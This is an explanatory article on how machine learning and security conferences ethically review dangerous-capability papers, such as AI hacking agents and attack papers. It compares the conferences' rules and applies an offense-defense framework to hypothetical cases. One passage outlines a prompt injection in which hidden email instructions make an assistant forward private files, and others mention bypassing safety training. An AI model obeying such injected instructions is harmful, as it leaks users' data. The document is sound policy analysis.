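# Ethics review of dangerous-capability papers at machine learning conferences

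## How a paper reaches ethics review

The large machine learning conferences run ethics review alongside ordinary peer review. A reviewer who suspects an ethical problem in a submission flags the paper, and volunteers with a background in ethics then write an opinion for the people who decide whether to accept it. NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) all have some form of ethics review.

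NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) list eight areas of risk, including research on human subjects, copyright, discrimination and environmental impact. Another is "safety and security", which covers papers showing, for example, that an AI system can break into computers. A complaint about such a paper goes through the same steps as a complaint about a dataset collected without consent.

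### Why conferences matter

In most sciences, journal articles count most, and conferences are where people discuss work in progress. In computer science, conferences are a primary place of publication, as *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) explains, and their reviewers judge whole manuscripts, while other fields' conferences judge abstracts. Luo (2025), in *ICLR Points*, describes top conferences as particularly influential in academic decisions, and *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process* makes the same point about researchers' careers. Authors therefore have a strong reason to do what a conference asks, and ethics review gets most of its power from that incentive.

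A conference can withhold its approval and a place in the program, which bring attention and credit, but it has much less power over whether a paper becomes public. The NeurIPS 2026 main track handbook lets authors post a preprint, a public version under their own names, before or during review. A paper describing a hacking tool may therefore have been online for months when an ethics reviewer first opens it.

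NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reported 21,575 valid submissions to the main track and 5,290 acceptances, just under a quarter. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions and accepted 5,355, based on 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers.

No one can read every submission, so conferences divide the work in layers. Technical reviewers, who often have their own papers under review, each judge the scientific merit of a handful of papers. An area chair oversees the reviews of a group of papers, leads the discussion and writes a meta-review, which sums up the reviews and recommends a decision. At NeurIPS, each senior area chair oversees about ten area chairs, and the program chairs run the whole selection process.

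Ethics reviewers are not part of this hierarchy. In 2022, NeurIPS invited 328 people with varied backgrounds in AI ethics to serve (NeurIPS, 2022). In 2026, it asked volunteers to nominate themselves through a form and review up to five papers each (NeurIPS, 2026). The two ethics review chairs that year were Stephanie Hyland of Microsoft Research and Emanuel Moss of Intel.

### Dual use and the papers at issue

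A result or tool is dual use if it has both beneficial and harmful uses. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* give the example of machine learning methods for drug discovery, which researchers have shown can also help design biochemical weapons.

The label, taken loosely, fits almost everything in the field, because a better training algorithm helps anyone who trains a model. The NeurIPS paper checklist, a questionnaire that authors attach to their submission, therefore asks about direct paths to harm. Authors who improve image generators might mention deepfakes, but those who propose a generic method for optimizing neural networks need not mention that it could speed up the training of deepfake models.

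A dangerous-capability paper measures, demonstrates or supplies an AI ability that someone could use for serious harm. A paper that only measures such an ability might report how often current language models succeed at breaking into test servers. Governments and companies can use the score to judge how worried to be, but it is of little use to a criminal. The test set behind the score can be more useful to a criminal, because anyone who can grade a model on a task can usually train it to do better.

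Other papers supply the dangerous capability itself, for example by including runnable code for an agent that breaks into servers. The same code creates both the benefit and the hazard. Withholding it reduces the hazard but makes it harder for other researchers to check the paper's claim.

Attack papers describe a way to make an AI system or other software fail or misbehave, such as wording that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The target often has an owner who could repair the flaw, so the authors can use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the owner before they publish and allow time for a repair. In its 2023 guidelines, NeurIPS also expects defenses or other mitigations alongside a new attack that could favor malicious users. Many attack papers are harmless, such as those that fool a laboratory image classifier, but some describe attacks practical enough to make them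 dangerous-capability papers as well.

### One submission at NeurIPS 2026

Suppose a team has built an AI agent that finds and exploits flaws in web servers, and submits a paper about it to NeurIPS 2026. The main deadlines come from the conference calendar (NeurIPS, 2026), and the reviewing periods come from the guidelines for the Evaluations and Datasets track (NeurIPS, 2026). That track follows the main track's timetable.

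| Dates in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| May 4 and 6 | Authors submit the abstract, then the full paper with its checklist |
| May 29 – June 25 | Technical reviewers write reviews and can raise ethics flags |
| July 6 – 20 | Main ethics review period |
| July 13 – 22 | Area chairs write initial meta-reviews |
| July 22 | Authors see their reviews |
| July 22 – August 3 | Authors respond, then discuss with reviewers and area chairs |
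| July 22 – August 13 | Emergency ethics review, for late requests |
| August 3 – 10 | Reviewers and area chairs confer without the authors |
| August 10 – 17 | Area chairs write final meta-reviews |
| September 24 | Authors learn the decision |

The team completes a checklist of sixteen questions, answering each with yes, no or not applicable. Three questions bear on the hacking agent: whether the research conforms to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, whether the paper discusses negative effects on society, and whether the authors have safeguards for releasing models at high risk of misuse. NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but a "no" answer is generally not a ground for rejection. The sentence or two of justification for each answer is optional, as is a separate section on broader impact. Ethics reviewers can see the answers, though, so a careless answer may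 cause problems for the team later.

**Technical review.** Reviewers grade the paper on quality, clarity, significance and originality, then give it an overall score from 1 to 6. Ethics comes up in several places on the NeurIPS review form. In one item, reviewers assess whether the authors have dealt adequately with limitations and negative impact. The definitions of the two top scores require that the paper have "no unaddressed ethical considerations", and a reviewer may give the lowest score because of such considerations. The ethics flag appears only near the end of the form. A reviewer who dislikes the hacking agent can therefore mark the paper down without flagging it, and a count of ethics flags would not include that case.

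Technical reviewers and area chairs can both raise an ethics flag on a paper, and the handbook tells area chairs to make sure that questionable papers get one. In the Evaluations and Datasets track, where a benchmark for hacking ability would normally be submitted, NeurIPS tells reviewers to flag a paper only if it appears to raise an issue under the Code of Ethics and they do not feel confident enough to judge how serious the issue is or to suggest a remedy. One example is a dataset for testing child-safety guardrails that seems to lack proper access controls, reviewed by someone who does not know the best practice in that field. Reviewers who do know it should put their advice in the ordinary review.

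Relying on reviewers' flags is a sensible way to ration experts' time. It also means that whether a paper is flagged depends as much on the reviewer's doubt as on the paper's hazard. An expert reviewer who is sure of the answer, rightly or wrongly, will not flag the paper.

The same track's rules push authors to release their work openly. If the main contribution is a reusable tool, authors must release the code when they submit, and reviewers are to reject a paper without code unless the authors give a convincing reason. Authors may restrict access to a dataset only in rare cases, for ethical or public-interest reasons. A team with a hazardous benchmark therefore has to argue for an exception before any ethics reviewer sees the paper.

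**Assignment.** If someone flags the hacking paper, NeurIPS assigns it ethics reviewers, who in effect join the group already judging it. Ideally, they know something about computer security. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organizers used an algorithm to match papers to reviewers' expertise and gave each flagged paper two ethics reviewers. In 2026, volunteers had two weeks to review up to five papers each, and the first week overlapped with ICML.

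The ethics reviewer has a narrower job than the technical reviewer. Under NeurIPS's 2024 guidelines, the ethics reviewer confirms or disproves each flagged concern. The reviewer also looks for concerns that nobody flagged, judges whether the authors' mitigations are sufficient, and may suggest others. Finding no problem is acceptable, and a paper need not remove a risk completely. For the hacking agent, the reviewer judges whether criminals would gain much from the paper and whether steps such as withholding part of the code are enough.

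A narrow ethics review can still take time. The 2021 organizers did not require ethics reviewers to read papers in full, but Bengio and colleagues found that reviewers could hardly judge the authors' reflections on harm unless they did.

Authors see the ethics reviews without the reviewers' names and can answer them. The timing is better than in 2021, when ethics review overlapped with the authors' first response and its results came only during the later discussion. In 2026, the main ethics review period ended two days before authors saw any reviews.

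A paper flagged late may receive its ethics review after the rebuttal deadline. In its July newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) set August 3 as the last day for rebuttals and August 13 as the last day for emergency ethics reviews. Under the handbook, authors should get a chance to respond to ethics reviewers, but the calendar has no obvious place for a reply to a review that arrives in those last ten days.

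Authors also cannot upload a revised paper during this period. If an ethics reviewer asks them to remove working exploits from the appendix, they can only promise to do so in the final version.

NeurIPS calls the main reviews the "sole decision-making process" for accepting or rejecting papers. Ethics reviewers advise but cannot reject papers. The program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, but NeurIPS reserves this for rare cases in which authors have "grossly violated" the Code of Ethics. In past cases of this kind, the organizers gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. The decision on the hacking paper will most likely depend on its scientific quality, with the ethics review as one more opinion to consider.

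In the 2026 call, the organizers describe ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive. Bengio and colleagues had already called ethics reviews "educational, not prohibitive". In keeping with this, NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers. It publishes the ordinary reviews of every accepted paper but lets authors decide whether to publish the ethics review. This protects them from suspicion when a reviewer may have flagged their paper by mistake. It also makes the system hard to study, because an outsider who reads an accepted paper about a hacking agent usually cannot tell whether anyone flagged it.

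### Origins in 2020

NeurIPS began ethics review in 2020, two years after Brent Hecht and colleagues had argued that peer review should take account of the harms of computing research. Its *Call For Papers* (2020) required every submission to include a statement of its potential broader impact, good and bad, and warned that the conference might reject papers on ethical grounds. The organizers also ran a pilot ethics review under Iason Gabriel, which in principle had more power over acceptance than the present one. According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), final acceptance of a flagged paper was to depend on a positive assessment by reviewers with expertise in ethics. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that only flagged papers with strong technical reviews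 went to the ethics advisers, and that the conference rejected four of those 13 and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove problematic data. In March 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with the checklist (NeurIPS, 2021). That year the organizers also began sending every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, however weak its science, so that all authors could learn from the comments. The Code of Ethics followed in April 2023.

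### What the evidence has to answer

A dangerous-capability paper reaches ethics review only if a technical reviewer or area chair notices a hazard and decides to ask for help, so the procedure's effect depends first on whether the right papers are flagged. Bengio and colleagues named uncertainty about which papers to flag as the biggest challenge they faced.

The volunteers who review flagged papers may lack the expertise to judge them. One may have to assess malware and another a method for designing toxic molecules, but someone who knows a great deal about consent and privacy may know little about either.

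Conference ethics review takes place after the research is complete, as Prunkl and colleagues point out, whereas an institutional review board, the committee that vets research on human subjects, reviews a study before it starts. Conference review can still affect the text, the code and data that the authors release, and the paper's place in the program. It might also affect what researchers choose to work on next, but that is much harder to observe.

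## What the written rules require

NeurIPS has the most detailed ethics rules of the large machine learning conferences, and ICML adapted its own from them. Both ask authors to discuss the harm their work could do and, where possible, to reduce it. Neither has a clause on AI systems that break into computers or help design pathogens, so reviewers have to judge papers on such systems under broader wording about safety, security and misuse. Computer security conferences, which have dealt with attack papers for much longer, often ask much more of authors.

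### From a compulsory statement to a code

In 2020, NeurIPS required an impact statement in a separate section outside the page limit. Authors who thought the question did not apply to them could write that. The checklist that replaced the statement in 2021 let authors discuss harm wherever they liked.

The 2026 NeurIPS handbook still suggests discussing a paper's societal impact in the introduction, the conclusion or the supplementary material. Any discussion in the main text has to fit within the nine pages allowed for content, alongside the results.

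An author could satisfy the statement or the checklist by describing a hazard candidly, but the 2023 code also sets standards of conduct, such as releasing risky models with safeguards. In its reviewer guidelines that year, NeurIPS called the code a "minimal standard" and said it would judge submissions partly on the depth of their ethical reflections. Only area chairs could reject a paper for gross violations, on the ethics reviewers' recommendation.

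The written penalties have since grown. In the 2026 handbook, NeurIPS reserves the right to investigate a paper at any time, including after publication. It may revoke the paper's publication status, inform the authors' institutions and share the authors' names with other conferences. This list seems to come from the handbook's anti-collusion policy, since it still refers to "the colluding parties". NeurIPS mentions only rejection on the separate web page for the code. The two versions have identical wording on safety and security, although the handbook's penalties are stiffer.

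### Hazard in the NeurIPS code

The safety clause applies most directly to a dangerous-capability paper. Under it, authors only have to consider whether their technology could foreseeably "harm, injure or kill people", including through misuse.

Under the same clause, NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems. Because the ban depends on the primary goal, it does not cover research on a drug-discovery model that can also propose toxic molecules, however lethal those molecules are.

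The security clause is more demanding. Under it, researchers should take concrete steps to recommend or implement protection if an application, once deployed, could "open security vulnerabilities or cause serious accidents". The wording mainly suits systems that are themselves insecure, such as a car's vision system that a sticker can fool. A hacking agent exploits existing vulnerabilities in other people's servers rather than opening new ones. A reviewer could reasonably apply the clause to such an agent, but only by reading it broadly.

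In another clause, under the heading of human rights, NeurIPS prohibits circulation of research that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Read literally, this would require NeurIPS to refuse nearly every practical attack paper, because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries and a tool that automates the break-in surely facilitates it. But NeurIPS evidently expects to receive such papers, since elsewhere in the code it gives instructions for papers "exposing a security vulnerability". The ban is probably meant for work that rests on illegal conduct or has little other use, though NeurIPS does not state this limit in the code.

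The code also has a list of measures for reducing harm, and two of them bear directly on hazardous papers:

- **Controlled release.** Authors should release models with a high risk of misuse "with necessary safeguards". NeurIPS gives the example of making users agree to a code of conduct before they get access. A criminal can agree to a code of conduct as easily as anyone else, so the example is weaker than the principle.
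- **Coordinated disclosure.** Authors who expose a vulnerability should follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. NeurIPS sets no deadline, does not require disclosure before submission, and has no fallback for owners without a procedure.

Other items on the list encourage openness. Researchers should make code, model weights and settings accessible so that outsiders can scrutinize them, and every submission needs enough information for others to reproduce its results. A description of the code can be enough for this, so authors have some room to withhold a working exploit.

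The checklist question about safeguards covers only data and models, with language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples. A hacking agent usually consists of ordinary code wrapped around someone else's language model. Its authors release neither a model nor a dataset, so they could defensibly answer "not applicable". NeurIPS acknowledges in its guidance on the question that effective safeguards are hard to provide, and asks for a good-faith effort.

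NeurIPS's Evaluations and Datasets track requires authors to release code with a reusable tool but only strongly encourages it for a new benchmark. The requirement therefore depends partly on how authors label their work, and a team with a collection of automated hacking tasks could plausibly choose either label.

Data are harder to withhold, because reviewers must be able to access a dataset without a personal request to the lead researcher. Any restriction on access must use an established and efficient process for checking credentials, so a hazardous dataset needs that process in place before the deadline. The submission must also include metadata on the dataset's limitations, sensitive content, intended uses and social impact. NeurIPS may reject a submission without review if these fields are empty or contain placeholder text.

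### ICML and ICLR

ICML's guidelines for 2026, *Research Ethics*, are much shorter than the NeurIPS code and refer readers to it for a fuller discussion. Authors must make a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated" with their methods, application or data, and must explain their decisions. ICML strongly encourages them to propose mitigations where feasible but does not require it.

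Since 2024, ICML has also required every paper to include an impact statement, in an unnumbered section outside the page limit. The requirement is similar in form to one that NeurIPS introduced in 2020 and dropped a year later. For papers whose only consequences are those of progress in machine learning, ICML provides a stock sentence stating that nothing needs highlighting. A paper presenting a hacking agent could include that sentence, but doing so would risk an ethics flag.

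The guidelines also allow that risks from general-purpose methods "being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways" may fall outside a paper's scope, and authors need not address them comprehensively. This is sensible for a new optimization algorithm, because authors would otherwise have to discuss every possible computer-assisted crime.

The difficult case is a general method that makes AI agents better at all long computer tasks, including hacking. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes how much hacking tools have gained from better general models. The developers of one tool, cochise, reported that its success rate rose 16- to 25-fold with a newer generation of language models. Anthropic did not train its Claude Mythos Preview model specifically for cybersecurity, yet the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company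 network. A good part of the increase in hacking ability therefore comes from general-purpose work, whose authors can often rely on the allowance.

How much the allowance covers depends on what counts as speculative, which changes over time. Happe and colleagues report that in July 2026 investigators documented the first ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model. An author who builds a better autonomous agent after that date can hardly call criminal use unforeseeable. ICML leaves it to individual reviewers to notice such changes.

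Ethical considerations also affect a paper's scores. ICML's reviewer instructions (2026) reserve the two highest of six ratings for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations. Reviewers may give a 2 ("reject") if authors addressed such considerations incompletely and a 1 ("strong reject") if they did not address them. As at NeurIPS, a technical reviewer who finds the discussion of misuse inadequate can recommend rejection without involving an ethics reviewer.

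ICLR's Code of Ethics is more general. It adapts principles from the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body in computing, including contributing to human well-being, avoiding harm and respecting privacy. The principle relevant to a hacking agent is avoiding harm, which authors can interpret in many ways. ICLR encourages but does not require an ethics statement of up to a page, and suggests "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications" as one of the subjects it could cover.

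### When ACL reviewers should flag a paper

ACL Rolling Review has the most explicit guidance on when to flag a paper for ethics review. It is the shared reviewing service for the Association for Computational Linguistics' conferences on natural language processing, which often receive papers on getting chatbots to misbehave.

ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* instruct ethics reviewers to look for "substantial ethical issues". An issue is substantial if the work carries an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of research in the field. This standard is relative, so if researchers routinely publish ways around chatbots' safety training, one more method is within the norms, whatever harm the practice does as a whole. Similarly, the first paper to show a language model running a cyberattack would have stood out far more than a later one, even if the later paper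 described a much better attacker.

The first example of a possible issue is dual use, but the fault described is that authors failed to consider how others might apply their research or failed to discuss ways to reduce the harm. Ethics reviewers have to tie each concern to the ACL's code of ethics and suggest a remedy, and they should not rely on national laws. In a sample review of a system that could reveal people's sexual orientation, the imagined reviewer sees no way to prevent the harm and concludes that the best the authors can do is promise not to share the model, data and code.

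*ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) mainly addresses the overuse of ethics flags. Most flagged papers had no justification for the flag, or only an entry such as "N/A" or "no ethical concerns". Many other reviewers flagged a paper because it lacked an ethics section, which ACL Rolling Review does not require. The ethics chairs assess flagged papers before assigning full reviews, so each unwarranted flag takes up their time.

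Alikhani and Prabhakaran also rule out several kinds of automatic flag. A dataset on a sensitive subject such as misinformation may have dual uses, but its content alone does not call for a full review. The same goes for papers in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, if the authors describe adequate precautions. By this reasoning, a reviewer who flagged a paper on a hacking agent would need to point to a specific problem, such as unrestricted release of working exploits. Ethics reviewers then don't have to read every paper with an alarming title, but technical reviewers must be able to recognize inadequate precautions.

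### Where cyber and biological capabilities fit

An ICML reviewer who flags a paper has to choose the expertise that an ethics reviewer would need. The form offers six named areas and "other". None of the six is about offensive capabilities:

| ICML 2026 category | Example or explanation from ICML | Fit with dangerous-capability papers |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | Hiring algorithms | None |
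| Inappropriate potential applications and impact | Applications tied to human rights, such as weapons | Best fit for a model that designs toxins; possible for a hacking agent |
| Responsible research practice | Approval of research on human subjects | Only for the conduct of the experiments |
| Privacy and security | Personally identifiable information | Likely choice for a hacking agent, because of the word "security" |
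| Legal compliance | Data protection, copyright, the EU AI Act | Possible, if the experiments broke a law or terms of use |
| Research integrity | Plagiarism, fraud | None; these cases go straight to the program chairs |

A reviewer flagging a paper on a hacking agent would probably choose "privacy and security", which is a poor fit. ICML's only example under that area is the identification of individuals in data, so the paper may well go to someone who knows about anonymization but has never read an exploit. Reviewers can tick several areas and must explain their concern in writing, which gives the organizers a chance to find a better match. The longest explanation in ICML's list covers eight practices banned by the EU AI Act, from social scoring to emotion recognition at work, none of which involves cyberattacks or biology.

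ICLR's review form has had a more suitable category for potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications, which would cover both kinds of paper. NeurIPS's "safety and security" category would also cover both. ACL Rolling Review relies on a written justification.

None of the four conferences has a separate category for cyber or biological capability. NeurIPS comes closest on the biological side, since its 2023 reviewer guidelines mention biochemical weapons and the code's reading list includes an article on dual use in drug discovery. The mention of biochemical weapons appears, oddly, under methods that someone could misuse "to produce contradictory results". None of the conferences sets a threshold, such as a list of pathogens or a level of hacking skill, that would automatically send a paper to ethics review.

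The life sciences have a separate category, "dual-use research of concern", for work that someone could misuse for biological warfare. Happe and colleagues suggest applying the idea to hacking research. Review boards would assess a new model's potential to spread offensive capability before publication. Researchers would not openly publish a model able to sabotage critical infrastructure by itself, and would test it only in isolation. Happe and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is limited, because a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, whereas a published agent costs very little to copy and run.

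### The rules at security conferences

Computer security research has always had to deal with attacks, and its conferences now state their expectations in their calls for papers. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) compared the 2026 rules of six of these conferences: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), its European counterpart EuroS&P, the ACM's CCS and AsiaCCS, and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). In the table, "conditional" covers items that apply only to certain papers and items that a conference encourages but does not require.

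| Item | USENIX Security | S&P | EuroS&P | CCS | NDSS | AsiaCCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titled ethics section | Required | Required | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| Stakeholder analysis | Required | – | – | Conditional | – | – |
| Analysis of benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Required | – |
| Mitigations | Required | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
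| Dual use or misuse | Conditional | – | – | Conditional | – | – |
| Report of ethics-board review | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| Coordinated disclosure | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |

All six conferences reserve the right to reject papers that do not comply. The row on dual use matters most for dangerous-capability papers, and it has among the fewest entries. No conference requires every paper to discuss misuse, and four have no item on it.

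The empty column for AsiaCCS slightly understates its rules. In its short ethics clause, AsiaCCS tells authors to clarify concerns about "highly critical vulnerabilities or exploits", which is more specific than anything in the ICML guidelines. For 2027, AsiaCCS also calls for a titled appendix in any paper that may raise ethical concerns.

USENIX Security has the fullest rules of the six. Every paper needs a one-page appendix called "Ethical Considerations", and the chairs may reject a paper without review if the appendix is missing, inadequate or wrongly named. By default it contains a stakeholder analysis, which has several parts:

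1. Authors identify everyone whom the research may affect, including companies, society at large and the research team.
2. They describe how the experiments affected each stakeholder, and how publication may do so now and in the future.
3. They explain which ethical principles they considered, starting from the *Menlo Report*, a 2012 statement of principles for computing research published by the US Department of Homeland Security.
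4. They list the harms they have mitigated and the harms they have not.
5. They justify the decision to do the research and, separately, the decision to publish it.

Step 2 covers misuse, although dual use is not a required heading, because people criminals might attack with a published tool are stakeholders in its publication. Stakeholder analysis is unfamiliar enough that one research group wrote *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), with worked examples from its own papers.

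USENIX Security treats publishing as a separate decision from doing the research, while the NeurIPS code and the ICML guidelines have no equivalent. USENIX Security reminds authors and reviewers that leaving finished research unpublished is sometimes the most ethical course. To justify their work, authors may not rely on earlier papers that used the same procedure, or on the approval of an institutional review board, since these boards often know little about computer security.

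USENIX Security's reviewers evaluate the ethics of every submission, whether or not anyone flags it. NDSS's process is closer to that of machine learning conferences. Its authors may leave out the ethics section if they see no issue, and an Ethics Review Board of security researchers from the program committee checks the papers that reviewers flag. NDSS authors must still anticipate and address the negative consequences of publishing, and both NDSS and EuroS&P may reject a paper that handles harms poorly, regardless of its scientific merit. CCS requires an ethics section in papers that raise ethical concerns, gives the analysis of real-world vulnerabilities as an example, and follows USENIX Security's policy for the details.

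Security conferences have different rules on coordinated disclosure. USENIX Security expects researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they discover it. It may reject a paper if the authors have not done so before submission, unless they argue convincingly that delay serves users better. The Financial Cryptography conference, under IFCA's *Ethics and Etiquette*, lets authors submit first if the paper describes in detail what they have done or plan to do about the flaw.

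The security conferences face the same conflict between openness and caution as the machine learning conferences. USENIX Security expects authors to make code and data available at submission, and under its *Ethics and open science policy*, failure to share them leads to rejection even after conditional acceptance. However, its call allows exceptions, including one for attack papers that lets authors withhold material to keep attackers from using a method before defenses are in place. Authors must explain this in a second compulsory appendix. CCS has a similar exception and suggests sharing partial or redacted material as a compromise.

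Happe and Cito doubt that these rules will contain much misuse, because authors can satisfy most of them by documenting harms. An agent tested in an isolated laboratory, without human participants, typically needs no ethics board. If it uses only known attacks, there is nothing to disclose to vendors. The two researchers would have conferences ask explicitly about release conditions and advice for defenders, and would also have authors tell AI companies when they have bypassed a model's safety training. Their criticism has force even against USENIX Security, where authors may list a harm as unmitigated and argue for publication anyway. But they have to make that argument where reviewers can see it. (How far authors of hacking papers meet such standards is a separate, empirical matter.)

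### One hacking agent under three sets of rules

A hypothetical team has built an agent that exploits known software flaws. Given the public description of a flaw, the agent writes an attack and breaks into a server that still runs the faulty version. The agent is a few thousand lines of code around a commercial language model. In tests on the team's own isolated machines, it exploited 30 of 40 flaws. Patches exist for all 40, but many organizations have not installed them.

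At the NeurIPS main track, the team must complete the checklist and should discuss negative effects in the paper. It could be enough to write a paragraph warning that criminals might use the agent against unpatched servers and advising administrators to install updates faster. That paragraph would also partly cover the concrete steps in the security clause. The team has nothing to do under the disclosure clause, because the software's owners already know about the flaws. The safeguards question arguably does not apply, because the team is not releasing a model. The team may publish the agent's code, or describe the code well enough for others to reproduce the results.

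A missing checklist would get the paper rejected without review. Otherwise, the main ethical risk is a low score from a technical reviewer who finds its ethics paragraph inadequate. Rejection on ethical grounds would require a gross violation of the code, which is unlikely if the team tested only on its own machines and wrote candidly about misuse. But if the organizers ever enforced a literal reading of the ban on research that facilitates illegal activity, they could reject the paper at once.

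The ICML version needs an impact statement. The stock sentence is not enough, and the allowance for speculative uses does not apply, because the risk comes directly from what the agent is for. The team has to describe the risk and explain its decisions, including whether to release the code. ICML encourages the team to propose mitigations, such as giving the code only to security researchers, but does not require any. A reviewer who finds the statement incomplete can give the paper a 2. A reviewer who instead flags the paper for ethics review will probably tick "privacy and security", and the ethics reviewer may know little about exploits.

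USENIX Security requires far more writing about the same agent. In the ethics appendix, the team would have to consider the organizations with unpatched servers, their customers, the makers of the faulty software, defenders who might use the agent for testing, and the AI company whose model it runs on. If the experiments broke that company's terms of service, the team should have weighed the risks beforehand. If the agent found a previously unknown flaw, the team would have to report it promptly, before submitting the paper.

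The team can share the code with reviewers at submission, in which case acceptance depends on the code staying public, or it can explain in the open-science appendix why it is withholding the code. The standard excuse for withholding an attack is that defenses are not yet deployed. That does not clearly apply here, because the patches are out but people have not installed them. The team could argue that an uninstalled patch is no defense, but reviewers might not agree.

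USENIX Security could reject the paper for a missing or inadequate appendix, for unexplained gaps in the shared material, or for experiments on live servers without careful analysis of the possible harm. It could also reject a paper whose appendices all met the requirements if reviewers were not persuaded that the team should publish the agent.

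## When publishing a dangerous result helps or harms: the theory

Whether a team should publish a hacking agent depends largely on whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it. Conference rules give reviewers little help in judging this. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) split the question into factors that a reviewer can consider one at a time. They tentatively concluded that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software security.

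Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics drew on the same field. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and released it to help others prepare defenses. Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that AI researchers were applying conclusions that hold for software flaws to AI without checking that they hold there too.

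### Who gains from a publication

Publication adds little to the danger if attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or learning it from each other. This condition has to be considered for all likely attackers, since a state intelligence service may be able to reproduce a result that most criminals cannot. The added danger also depends on which knowledge the paper reveals, because many groups could rebuild a model from a paper, but few outside the research community could have had the original idea.

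Researchers also often defend publishing a result by arguing that another laboratory will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that researchers set this argument aside and ask which decision they would want the whole field to follow. Otherwise, each of ten laboratories can justify publishing by pointing to the other nine, and all ten publish. This advice is more useful to a conference writing a general rule than to a reviewer judging one paper, who can't control what other laboratories publish.

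To use a paper, attackers must also come across it, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. The people who gain most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Each part of a publication has its own zone. A new insight helps experts who were already close to finding it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, because experts could write their own from the paper. Trained model weights help people who cannot afford the training. This distinction between parts is probably the framework's most useful idea for a conference, because it can ask authors to hold back one part and publish the rest.

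A publication helps defenders if it tells them something new that they can act on. Often there is no good fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and admitted that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon.

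A fix also has to reach the people at risk. The owner of a website can repair it for every user at once, and much downloaded software updates itself, but someone has to change locks building by building. The more work separate people must do to apply a fix, the longer attackers can use the published method.

These factors cover only security. Publication also advances science and the economy, and it lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing. A paper could therefore help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

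### Why AI may differ from software security

Most of these factors favor disclosing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it spreads quickly. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Coordinated disclosure is therefore usually good policy.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected many misuses of AI to exploit social habits, which are much harder to patch. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone to get money from a company. The fraud exploited the habit of recognizing people by voice, which nobody wants to give up. Some researchers had proposed warning the public about fake text, but people who learn to distrust what they read may also stop believing true reports.

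Software that detects AI output is a partial defense. Grover's developers found that the articles that got past a detector were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Screening telephone calls for fake voices would require surveillance and sometimes flag real callers. The likely defenders are often large technology companies whose many AI researchers may well make the discovery without the paper.

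This argument is about impersonation and disinformation, so it applies to some dangerous-capability papers better than others. A hacking agent attacks software, which people can patch, although they often don't, as the earlier example of 40 patched but still exploitable flaws shows. Defending against a model that helps design pathogens is harder. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, which removes much of the defensive benefit of publishing. For AI agents that do research by themselves, the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that the balance is unsettled and that no public benchmark measures it.

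### Two invented papers

The first hypothetical paper exposes a flaw in an AI assistant that one company sells. The assistant reads customers' email, and because it is allowed to send mail without asking the user, a message with hidden instructions can make it forward private files to a stranger. The second paper presents a cheap way to train small models to find and exploit software flaws, and includes code and trained weights that run on a single workstation.

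| Factor | Flaw in an email assistant | Cheap training for hacking |
|---|---|---|
| What attackers already have | Perhaps this flaw; certainly the general trick | A few states may have something similar; most criminals do not |
| Ability to use the result | Very high, since one email is enough | High with the weights, lower with the text alone |
| Whether a fix exists | Yes: the assistant asks before it sends | No single fix; every flaw the model finds needs its own patch |
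| How fast the fix spreads | At once, on the company's servers | Slowly, as each organization installs patches |

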